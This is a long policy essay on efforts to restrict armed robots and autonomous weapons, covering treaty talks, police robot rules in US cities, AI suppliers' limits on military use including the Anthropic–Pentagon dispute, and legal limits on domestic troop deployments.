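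Fear of an enemy can also undo a rule about where weapons are allowed. Lithuania's constitution bans nuclear weapons and foreign military bases from the country. In July 2026 its parliamentary parties agreed on a plan to lift the ban on nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026), and 50 lawmakers proposed the amendment the next day. By October, Euronews' *Lithuania takes further step towards lifting nuclear weapons ban* (2026) reported further progress and Russian objections.

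Lithuania's ban and the mine treaty's both cover a whole country. A rule that only kept armed robots out of cities might survive a foreign threat better, because the army could still use the robots at the border. The rule would be hardest to keep in a city near the front, where residents might want the robots close by.

### Thirteen years of campaigning against autonomous weapons

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that paid for the international polls, has demanded binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014.

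At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference instead scheduled ten days of talks for 2022. A US proposal for a voluntary code of conduct got little support.

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. Many governments then backed the campaign. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are right,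 which lets it support the idea without accepting a date.

The 163 states make up 84% of the UN's members, but the resolution is not binding. The CCW, whose 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, can adopt binding rules, but any member can block them. Campaigners asked the conference to allow one year for negotiating a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process that would produce a non-binding document.

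Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate". The conference therefore agreed to "develop" an instrument, as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports.

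Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, so the members could still reject a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the mandate a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

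The mandate is a small advance on 2021, because the experts have already agreed on elements that an instrument could contain. But in 13 years, the campaign has won over governments without changing the position of those whose agreement is most needed. It also lacks some of the advantages that helped the campaign against mines, because autonomous weapons have far fewer documented victims so far and jamming in Ukraine has raised their military value.

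Campaigners could take the negotiations elsewhere, as they did with mines and cluster munitions. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, where Russia and the United States would each have one vote and no veto. Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if no country that made the weapons joined it, according to A News's *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

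The treaty banning nuclear weapons supports the diplomats' objection. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it at a UN conference, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The mine treaty is a more encouraging precedent because many of its members had mines to give up. Autonomous weapons probably fall between the two. Many countries could make a simple one, but only a few could build a large robot force, and the leaders of those few would be the hardest to bind by treaty.

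### Why a treaty on war would not protect protesters

The CCW covers armed conflict, including civil war, but a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots, isolated violence and similar disturbances. The experts' new mandate also concerns international humanitarian law, which governs war. Even a strong protocol could therefore stop a president from using autonomous weapons against a foreign army without stopping him from using them against a demonstration. Human rights law would still limit his use of force, but it does not specifically ban these weapons.

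Other treaties have produced similar gaps. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans armies from using tear gas as a method of warfare, but police may use it against rioters. Many police forces also carry bullets that expand inside the body, although an 1899 declaration prohibits them in wars between its members. Governments accepted these limits on war partly because they kept the weapons for use at home.

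The mine treaty is stricter, because its members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which covers a government's own territory and citizens. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same wording, but such a treaty would be harder to agree on, because governments that accept restrictions on foreign wars may not want other countries to question how they police their streets.

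Even that wording would leave remote-controlled weapons legal. A leader would have to employ human operators, but he could still send armed robots into his capital if those operators were loyal. Citizens would need a national law to keep the robots out altogether.

Campaigning for a treaty could still make such a law more likely. Countries that join a treaty often have to pass laws to carry it out, and legislators could add rules for domestic use at the same time. But the publicity could also mislead voters, who might hear that governments had banned killer robots and assume the ban covered their own police.

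### What the famous cases leave out

| Weapon | Demand | Result | Rival explanation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Keep nuclear missiles away from cities | Nixon moved the first sites to missile fields | The system could not protect cities | Defunct; its successor closed in 1976 |
| MX | Keep 4,600 shelters out of Utah and Nevada | Reagan dropped the shelters and kept the missile | Cost, doubts about the plan, influential senators | Out of service since 2005 |
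| Euromissiles | Cancel the deployment | NATO deployed them; a 1987 treaty removed them | NATO's firmness and Gorbachev's reforms | The treaty ended in 2019 |
| Neutron bomb | Stop production | Carter postponed it; Reagan made it but kept it in the US | Carter's own doubts and hesitant allies | Out of US service |
| Blinding lasers | Ban them before armies use them | CCW ban in 1995 | Low military value | Ban in force |
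| Anti-personnel mines | Ban them completely | Treaty in 1997 | Many armies could manage without them | About 162 parties; five countries have left |
| Cluster munitions | Ban them completely | Treaty in 2008 | The heaviest users stayed out | 112 parties; one country has left |
| Autonomous weapons | Agree on binding rules | Two more years of talks | Rising military value and the consensus rule | Experts report in 2028 |

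Seven of these eight campaigns got at least part of what they wanted, but that does not mean protest usually works. People remember campaigns that were very large or that won. Many others failed without attracting much attention, and most weapons never faced a large campaign.

Sentinel is a famous case, but taken alone it makes Americans look much less willing to live beside nuclear weapons than they were. From the late 1950s the Army had kept Nike Hercules missiles, many of them with nuclear warheads, around Chicago, Seattle and other American cities, and they provoked little lasting protest. Armed robots could become just as familiar if the first ones were used only for unalarming jobs such as guarding a fence.

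Some early limits also failed, and the public has largely forgotten them. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not join it. All three bombed from the air in the First World War, by which time aircraft had become too useful to give up.

A made-up example shows why the choice of cases matters. Suppose governments plan 100 weapons and protesters oppose 40 of them. The governments drop 10 of those 40, and also 15 of the 60 that nobody opposed, for reasons such as cost. They have dropped a quarter of each group, so protest has made no difference. A history of the protests would still include ten apparent victories, because it would leave out the weapons dropped without protest.

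A list of famous campaigns can also leave out successes, because leaders may avoid plans they expect the public to oppose. A defence ministry that remembers Sentinel may never propose a missile site near a city, so residents will have nothing to protest against. A president who expected a furious reaction to armed robots in Chicago might leave them in their depot.

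## Public pressure on police robots and on AI suppliers

Police in American cities have used robots for years, so residents have been able to object to machines they could see. In some places they persuaded the police to give up a robot or to promise not to arm one. Other people, including some employees, have put pressure on the companies that make robots and AI.

### Dallas, San Francisco and New York

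On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest in Dallas, then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, and Texas did not ban the tactic. Few politicians wanted to argue that the police should have taken greater risks to capture Johnson, because he had murdered five people and was threatening to kill more.

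San Francisco debated the same tactic because, since 2022, state law has required California's police forces to get approval from elected local officials for their military-style equipment. The city's police therefore had to write down how they might use their robots. Their draft policy allowed them to kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other kind of force would be enough. The city's Board of Supervisors approved it by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. After a week of national news coverage and a protest outside City Hall, the supervisors reversed their decision on 6 December in a second vote, which is normally a formality. They banned deadly force by police robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

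The Dallas police did not need to ask anyone, so their critics could object only afterwards. In San Francisco, opponents had a week between the votes and knew which politicians to call. But in March 2024 the city's voters passed a measure that gave the police more freedom to use drones and cameras. The measure did not change the ban on deadly robots, though its passage suggests that people who reject one police machine may welcome others.

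In 2020 New York's police leased an unarmed four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics and called it Digidog. Early in 2021 videos showed it at a home in the Bronx and in a public housing block in Manhattan, and critics accused the city of testing surveillance equipment on poor residents. The police ended the lease that April, months early. Mayor Eric Adams, a former police captain who took office in 2022, brought the robot back in April 2023, when the city bought two for $750,000. He blamed a few loud people for the earlier cancellation.

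Digidog, an unarmed robot dog, caused more trouble for New York's police than the robot that killed Johnson caused for the police in Dallas. Many viewers could imagine Digidog in their own building, but hardly anyone expected to be in Johnson's position. A leader who began by using armed robots against people the public feared would probably meet little resistance.

### What the rules forbid and what they leave open

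Since 2018 federal law has prohibited flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration. Matthew Guariglia of the digital-rights group EFF said in 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* that he did not see how armed police drones could be legal. But the head of the agency, whom the president appoints, could allow them.

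Some states and cities have rules of their own, which differ in what they count as a weapon and a robot.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law, 2018 | Flying a drone with a dangerous weapon | Exceptions by the aviation agency; ground robots |
| North Dakota, 2015 | Lethal weapons on police drones | Less-lethal weapons; ground robots |
| Virginia | Armed drones in the hands of state and local agencies | Ground robots; federal agencies |
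| Illinois, 2023 | Weapons on police drones | Ground robots; federal agencies |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Deadly force by police robots | Less-lethal force; a later vote by the supervisors |
| New Orleans, July 2026 | Weapons and hazardous materials on police drones | Ground robots; a new edition of the police manual |

The sponsor of North Dakota's 2015 bill wanted to ban all weapons on police drones, but a police lobbyist persuaded lawmakers to ban only lethal ones. Hollister's *Illinois now lets cops fly drones over events* reports that in June 2023 Illinois gave the police more freedom to fly drones and barred them from attaching weapons. Giving the police something they wanted in the same law may have made the ban easier to pass.

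California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill by Assemblymember Akilah Weber that would have made it illegal to make, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon, with no exception for the police. The bill had support from both parties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024), Weber felt "blindsided" by late opposition. Newsom wrote that the police sometimes use robots with less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out of buildings. Police Magazine described this as almost word for word the police lobby's argument. He had a point, since a robot that fires tear gas into a house may spare both an officer and the suspect from harm. A ban on only deadly force would have met this objection, but it would also have let police buy robots with launchers that could later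 fire something deadlier.

State laws on police robots mainly restrict state and local police. States generally cannot regulate how federal agencies do their work, so a president could send armed robots into Chicago under federal command despite the Illinois law. Federal agencies have already looked at robots for domestic use. In February 2022, the Department of Homeland Security announced that it was testing unarmed robot dogs for patrols on the Mexican border.

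### Drone makers and police manuals

In June 2026 EFF warned that the country had "precious little time" to stop the police from arming drones and robots. It argued that whether this happened depended more on the ethics of the companies than on any law. Police drones are spreading fast. A department usually needs a federal waiver to send a drone to an emergency call before an officer arrives. EFF reports that the aviation agency granted 976 of these waivers from 2018 to April 2025, and more than that in the following ten months.

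One reason for the warning was Skydio, an American company that supplies drones to many police departments. In July 2020 it published a promise not to put weapons on its drones and to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a podcast on 15 June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, took back the promise not to arm its drones. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that he confirmed the US Army had tested grenade droppers on Skydio drones, and that objections inside the company had not stopped the tests. A human operator released the grenades, and Bry did not withdraw the company's opposition to autonomous weapons.

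Bry argued that soldiers, who answer to elected leaders, are better placed than engineers to decide how to use a drone. He added that such promises deter only responsible buyers, since terrorists ignore a company's terms of service. DroneXL takes the argument seriously but points out that it removes every limit on what Skydio may sell. Skydio made its promise when it still sold drones to hobbyists and dropped the promise after becoming a military contractor.

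He was talking about the armed forces, so his remarks don't show that Skydio will help the police to arm drones. EFF was also worried about Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The drones would crash into a gunman or spray him with irritants. Axon, which makes Tasers, had proposed a similar drone for schools in 2022, armed with a Taser, but paused the project within days, after a public outcry and the resignation of most of its ethics board.

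In New Orleans a few activists stopped a change that most residents never heard about. The 2024 police manual banned weapons on drones, and a police captain assured the city council in April 2026 that none were armed. On 24 June the council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000 on expanding the use of Skydio drones in the French Quarter. At about the same time, a new manual, dated 21 June, appeared on the police website. It allowed armed drones with the superintendent's written permission. According to 404 Media, the local group Eye on Surveillance began calling council members. The manual disappeared on 30 June, and the next day's version banned weapons on drones again.

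The police said that it was only a draft and that they would not arm drones. They might have corrected it even without the calls. Even so, the case shows that a police manual gives little protection, because the department could rewrite it without asking the council. It also shows that a small group can apply enough pressure if someone reads the documents and the group calls elected officials.

Chinese companies showed humanoid robots for riot control at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. A display at a trade fair is weak evidence that any police force will use them. If one does, residents will have no elected council to complain to and no independent court that could stop the police. Public anger can still change policy in China, as in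 late 2022, when the government dropped its Covid lockdowns within weeks of street protests. But the lockdowns were also hurting the economy, whereas riot-control robots would help the government deal with future protests.

### The robot makers' pledge and Project Maven

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else to do so. They also said they would try to check how customers planned to use them. Videos of home-made armed robots had alarmed the companies, and they worried that the public would stop trusting robots.

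The promise covered only the companies that signed it, and Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military and had shown one with a rifle in 2021, did not. Even a signatory has trouble controlling a robot after selling it. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a robot dog that carried a rifle and closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military, but its robots are cheap and widely available.

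Google promised not to build AI for weapons because its staff demanded it. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and Google was one of its contractors. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

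The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, so the employees changed what Google did but did not stop the project. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its promises about weapons and surveillance. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with them on national security. By then Google's rivals were selling AI to the Pentagon, and Google's staff had less influence. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with Israel.

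### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, had a closer relationship with the Pentagon than Google did in 2018. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

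That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but would not give up those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

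The argument about reliability will lose its force if Claude becomes more accurate, and Amodei's essay supports giving democracies AI weapons. His argument about surveillance gets stronger as AI improves, because a more capable system can follow more people. The restriction on surveillance is therefore the more likely of the two to last, and it also does more to protect citizens from their own government.

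Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

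Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Why the Pentagon thinks the decision belongs to government

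Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but they don't elect the heads of software companies. A citizen who thinks the law allows too much can campaign to change it, but she has no such influence over a contractor's terms of service, which the contractor might rewrite next year to suit itself.

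Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of AI that military missions depend on. A commander may have built an operation around the software before discovering that the supplier considers that use forbidden.

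The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Officers under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the two sides disagreed mostly about who should write the rule.

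People who fear robot forces should take this argument seriously, because an army would be partly under private control if its suppliers decided which orders the software carried out. A later supplier might also have worse motives than Anthropic.

However, Anthropic had much less control than Hegseth suggested. The California court found that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or see what users asked it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

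The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives citizens less protection than it seems to, because the president's own lawyers often decide what is lawful. The argument from elections depends on voters being able to remove the president, so it is much weaker for AI that could help a president stay in office after losing.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law that Congress passed to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties.

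Her strongest evidence was the government's own conduct. The designation was based on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Lin cancelled the designation and made her earlier temporary order against the government permanent.

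On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to do things the military needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law is about what a supplier does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could change Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports.

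Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction matters because a company that openly refuses a use gives the government time to find another supplier, while a saboteur hides what he has done. If the law treats them alike, a company has less reason to be open about its restrictions.

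The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. In practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, warning that companies will avoid setting safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for ones it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the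 executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons, and that its contract reflected them. But it allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had rejected.

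The contract wording that OpenAI published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not weaken the limit by changing its policy. But the policy at the time required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and did not require a person to approve every attack. The limit may therefore rule out very little that the Pentagon wanted to do.

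OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. It said it would provide the AI through remote computers instead of installing it in weapons, run its own safety software, and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards could be stronger than Anthropic's restrictions, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. They would also give a private firm more direct control over military software than Hegseth had objected to. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI added clearer wording against the surveillance of Americans.

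Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He runs a competitor and had just lost a large customer, so his opinion is not independent. Outsiders cannot check how the safeguards work on secret networks.

### Which restrictions lasted

A week of public anger led San Francisco to ban deadly robots, and EFF still cited the ban as an example in June 2026, three and a half years later. New York's police stopped using their robot dog for two years. Skydio kept its promise on weapons for nearly six years, and Google kept its own for six years and eight months. The robot makers have not withdrawn their pledge, but it is only four years old.

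The promises that ended did so without a public fight, after New York got a new mayor, Skydio got military customers and Google's competitors moved into defence work. A mayor or a few executives could end each restriction, and the people who had once objected were no longer paying attention. Undoing a state law or San Francisco's policy would require a public vote, which would give opponents a date and someone to lobby.

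This favours writing a placement limit into law, though a handful of well-known cases can't establish how long such laws usually last. The laws have also faced less pressure than the companies' promises, because few police forces have tried hard to arm their drones, while Google and Skydio were turning down sales in a growing market. North Dakota's law has survived since 2015 partly because it forbids little.

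### Whether a company's refusal is public pressure

Anthropic's executives, not voters, decided to refuse, at a time when few Americans were following the dispute. The public became involved afterwards, when enough people downloaded Claude to put it at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court. Such support can make it easier for a company to keep refusing, but it is very different from a vote on military AI.

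Anthropic's decision was more like a soldier's refusal, because it withheld something the government wanted. Google's engineers had done the same in 2018, and Gartzke's exception for knowledge work helps explain why their employer listened. But a government can make refusal expensive. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

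A supplier's refusal also protects citizens less than a soldier's does, because a leader who needs many units of soldiers may need only one AI company. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Suppose that five companies could do the work and each would refuse with probability 0.8, whatever the others did. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the government finds a willing supplier about 67% of the time. If the probability of refusal is 0.5, it finds one about 97% of the time. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, the other companies may be less willing to refuse than these figures assume.

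## Whether limits hold when a leader wants to break them

A law that kept armed robots out of cities would have to restrain the president who commands them. American law already limits how a president may use human troops at home, and since June 2025 Donald Trump has tested those limits by sending troops into several cities.

### The rules for human troops

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law, except where the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act was part of a retreat from using federal soldiers to protect Black voters in the South, and that retreat left those voters exposed. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, but prosecutors have apparently never won a conviction. They work for the president, who can also pardon anyone they convict.

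Robots might fall outside the Act, which forbids using "any part" of the Army or the other services. In 1975 a federal trial court in South Dakota, in a case about the siege of Wounded Knee, read those words to mean soldiers and not equipment. That reading doesn't bind other courts. The words sound broad enough to include machines, and a judge who saw an Army robot make an arrest might well read them that way. But another law allows the defence secretary to lend military equipment to the police. If a federal police agency borrowed the robots and used its own operators, the Act would probably not apply.

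The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. The president can send troops under it if a state asks for help against an insurrection, or if he believes rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He can also act when violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state can't or won't protect them. The Act does not define insurrection, set a time limit or require Congress's approval. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists, though later courts have kept some power to review his actions.

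A stricter law would have drawbacks too. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act to protect Black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, from a mob, against the governor's wishes. A rule that always required the governor's consent would have prevented him from doing so.

The National Guard is a part-time force that states and the federal government share. Its legal position depends on who has called it up.

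| Status of Guard members | Commander | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duty | Governor | State | No |
| State duty with federal funding | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Federal service | President | Federal government | Yes |
| Washington's own Guard | President | Federal government | Only in federal service, according to the Justice Department |

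### Los Angeles and Chicago

On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump took command of California's National Guard over the objections of Governor Gavin Newsom. He sent about 4,000 Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to the city. He relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard during an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. He did not invoke the broader Insurrection Act.

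Within a week of President Trump deploying the California National Guard, Judge Charles Breyer ordered him to return control of it to Governor Newsom, but three appeals judges let the deployment continue during the case. They said courts owed the president's judgment a "great level of deference".

In September, after a trial, Breyer's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) held that the government had also broken the Posse Comitatus Act. CBS News quotes his finding that the government had "systematically used armed soldiers" to set up traffic blockades and control crowds. The Army's training materials had listed such tasks as forbidden, but commanders had told the troops that a constitutional exception allowed some of them. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco judge rules Trump's use of military in LA violated federal* reports that Breyer wrote he was essentially ordering the government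 to follow the "(unedited) training materials". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says* reports that the appeals court paused this order as well.

Courts acted faster in Illinois. Within days of Trump's order to call up the Guard for Chicago, a judge blocked the deployment, and on 23 December the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let it start. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) explains that the majority thought the law probably doesn't allow a president to send the Guard where he could not legally send the regular military. Trump had not invoked any exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, so he could not show that he had this power. Law Dork points out that the ruling was preliminary. It also did not address the Insurrection Act, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that it might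 encourage presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard.

On 31 December Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, Oregon, but might send it back. The three appeals judges ruled on the Los Angeles order on 23 October 2026, 503 days after he gave it, and held by two votes to one that he had exceeded his powers. His claim of a rebellion "did not reflect a colorable assessment within a range of honest judgment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

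Trump obeyed the courts, so the limits did restrain him, but in Los Angeles he was able to use the troops for six months first. That delay is tolerable when soldiers are guarding federal buildings, but far too long if they are occupying a legislature.

### Washington

The president has more power in Washington, which is not a state and has no governor. In August 2025 Trump declared a crime emergency there and sent in the city's Guard, and more than a dozen states later contributed troops. In November Judge Jia Cobb ruled against the deployment. AP (2025) reported that an appeals court let it continue because the court thought Trump might well be right that the president "possesses a unique power" in a federal district. The same court called it "constitutionally troubling" to send one state's Guard into another state whose governor objects, according to BTPM (2025).

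At a hearing on 14 October 2026 about the National Guard deployment in Washington, D.C., the appeals judges asked the government whether a president's power to order such a deployment had any limits (AP, 2026). By then the Pentagon had extended the mission until Inauguration Day in January 2029 (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Trump's National Guard deployment in D.C. has been extended until 2029*). The troops were still in the city in late November.

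Governors have had more effect than judges on the size of the National Guard deployment in Washington. Troops from other states are on state duty with federal funding, so their governors can call them home. Brown (2026), in *Nearly 3,000 Guard Troops Remain in D.C. as Louisiana Sends More*, reports that the total fell below 3,000 after 11 states withdrew their troops. In November 2026, voters elected Democratic governors in six states that had a combined 662 troops in Washington, including 514 from Georgia. Dempsey and Jaime (2026), in *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home*, write that Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has criticised the mission but has not announced a recall.

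A governor's control protects residents only if the governor disagrees with the president. Louisiana's governor wanted the National Guard in New Orleans, and up to 350 soldiers patrolled there for eight months, until August 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *National Guard ends eight-month deployment to New Orleans*).

### What robots would have changed

Money has not been much of an obstacle. The government has paid to keep Guard members in Washington for over a year. In January 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that keeping 1,000 Guard members in an American city costs $18 million to $21 million a month, or roughly $20,000 per member. A humanoid robot that cost $18 an hour and worked 126 hours a week would cost about $9,800 a month, though an armed one would cost more.

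The supply of people is a tighter limit. To put 3,000 soldiers in each of 50 cities, the government would need 150,000, about a third of the National Guard. Many of them would have to leave civilian jobs, and others would have to relieve them after a few months. A government with enough robots could keep them in all 50 cities indefinitely.

Robots would not have arrived much sooner, because the first Guard soldiers were in Los Angeles within a day of Trump's order. The Marines took a few days longer, partly because they had to train in crowd control.

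Robots would also have spared the government casualties and the grief they cause. In November 2025 a gunman shot two West Virginia Guard members near the White House, killing one of them, Sarah Beckstrom. But her death did not shorten the mission, and the administration responded by asking for 500 more troops.

Witnesses would also struggle to say which robot did what. Breyer noted that protective armour had often hidden the soldiers' identities, and identical machines would be even harder to tell apart. The robots' recordings could be much better evidence than a soldier's memory, but only if a court could get them before someone deleted them.

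The order in Los Angeles depended on about 4,700 troops going along with it. The same number of robots would need 1,880 operators if each control post had four operators and ran ten robots, and fewer than 100 if each post ran 200. Needing fewer people to comply might have made little difference there, because the soldiers obeyed anyway.

Robots would have made a bigger difference in Washington. Governors could withdraw their soldiers because the soldiers belonged to their states. If the Pentagon had owned 3,000 patrol robots, no governor could have recalled them, and the election in Georgia would not have affected how many were in the capital.

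### Pentagon policy and bills in Congress

None of these laws mentions autonomous weapons. The main American rules on them are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. The directive contains the rule on human judgment that OpenAI's contract relies on. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it puts them into service. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive a review if the military urgently needs a weapon.

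The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict where the military may keep one. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits.

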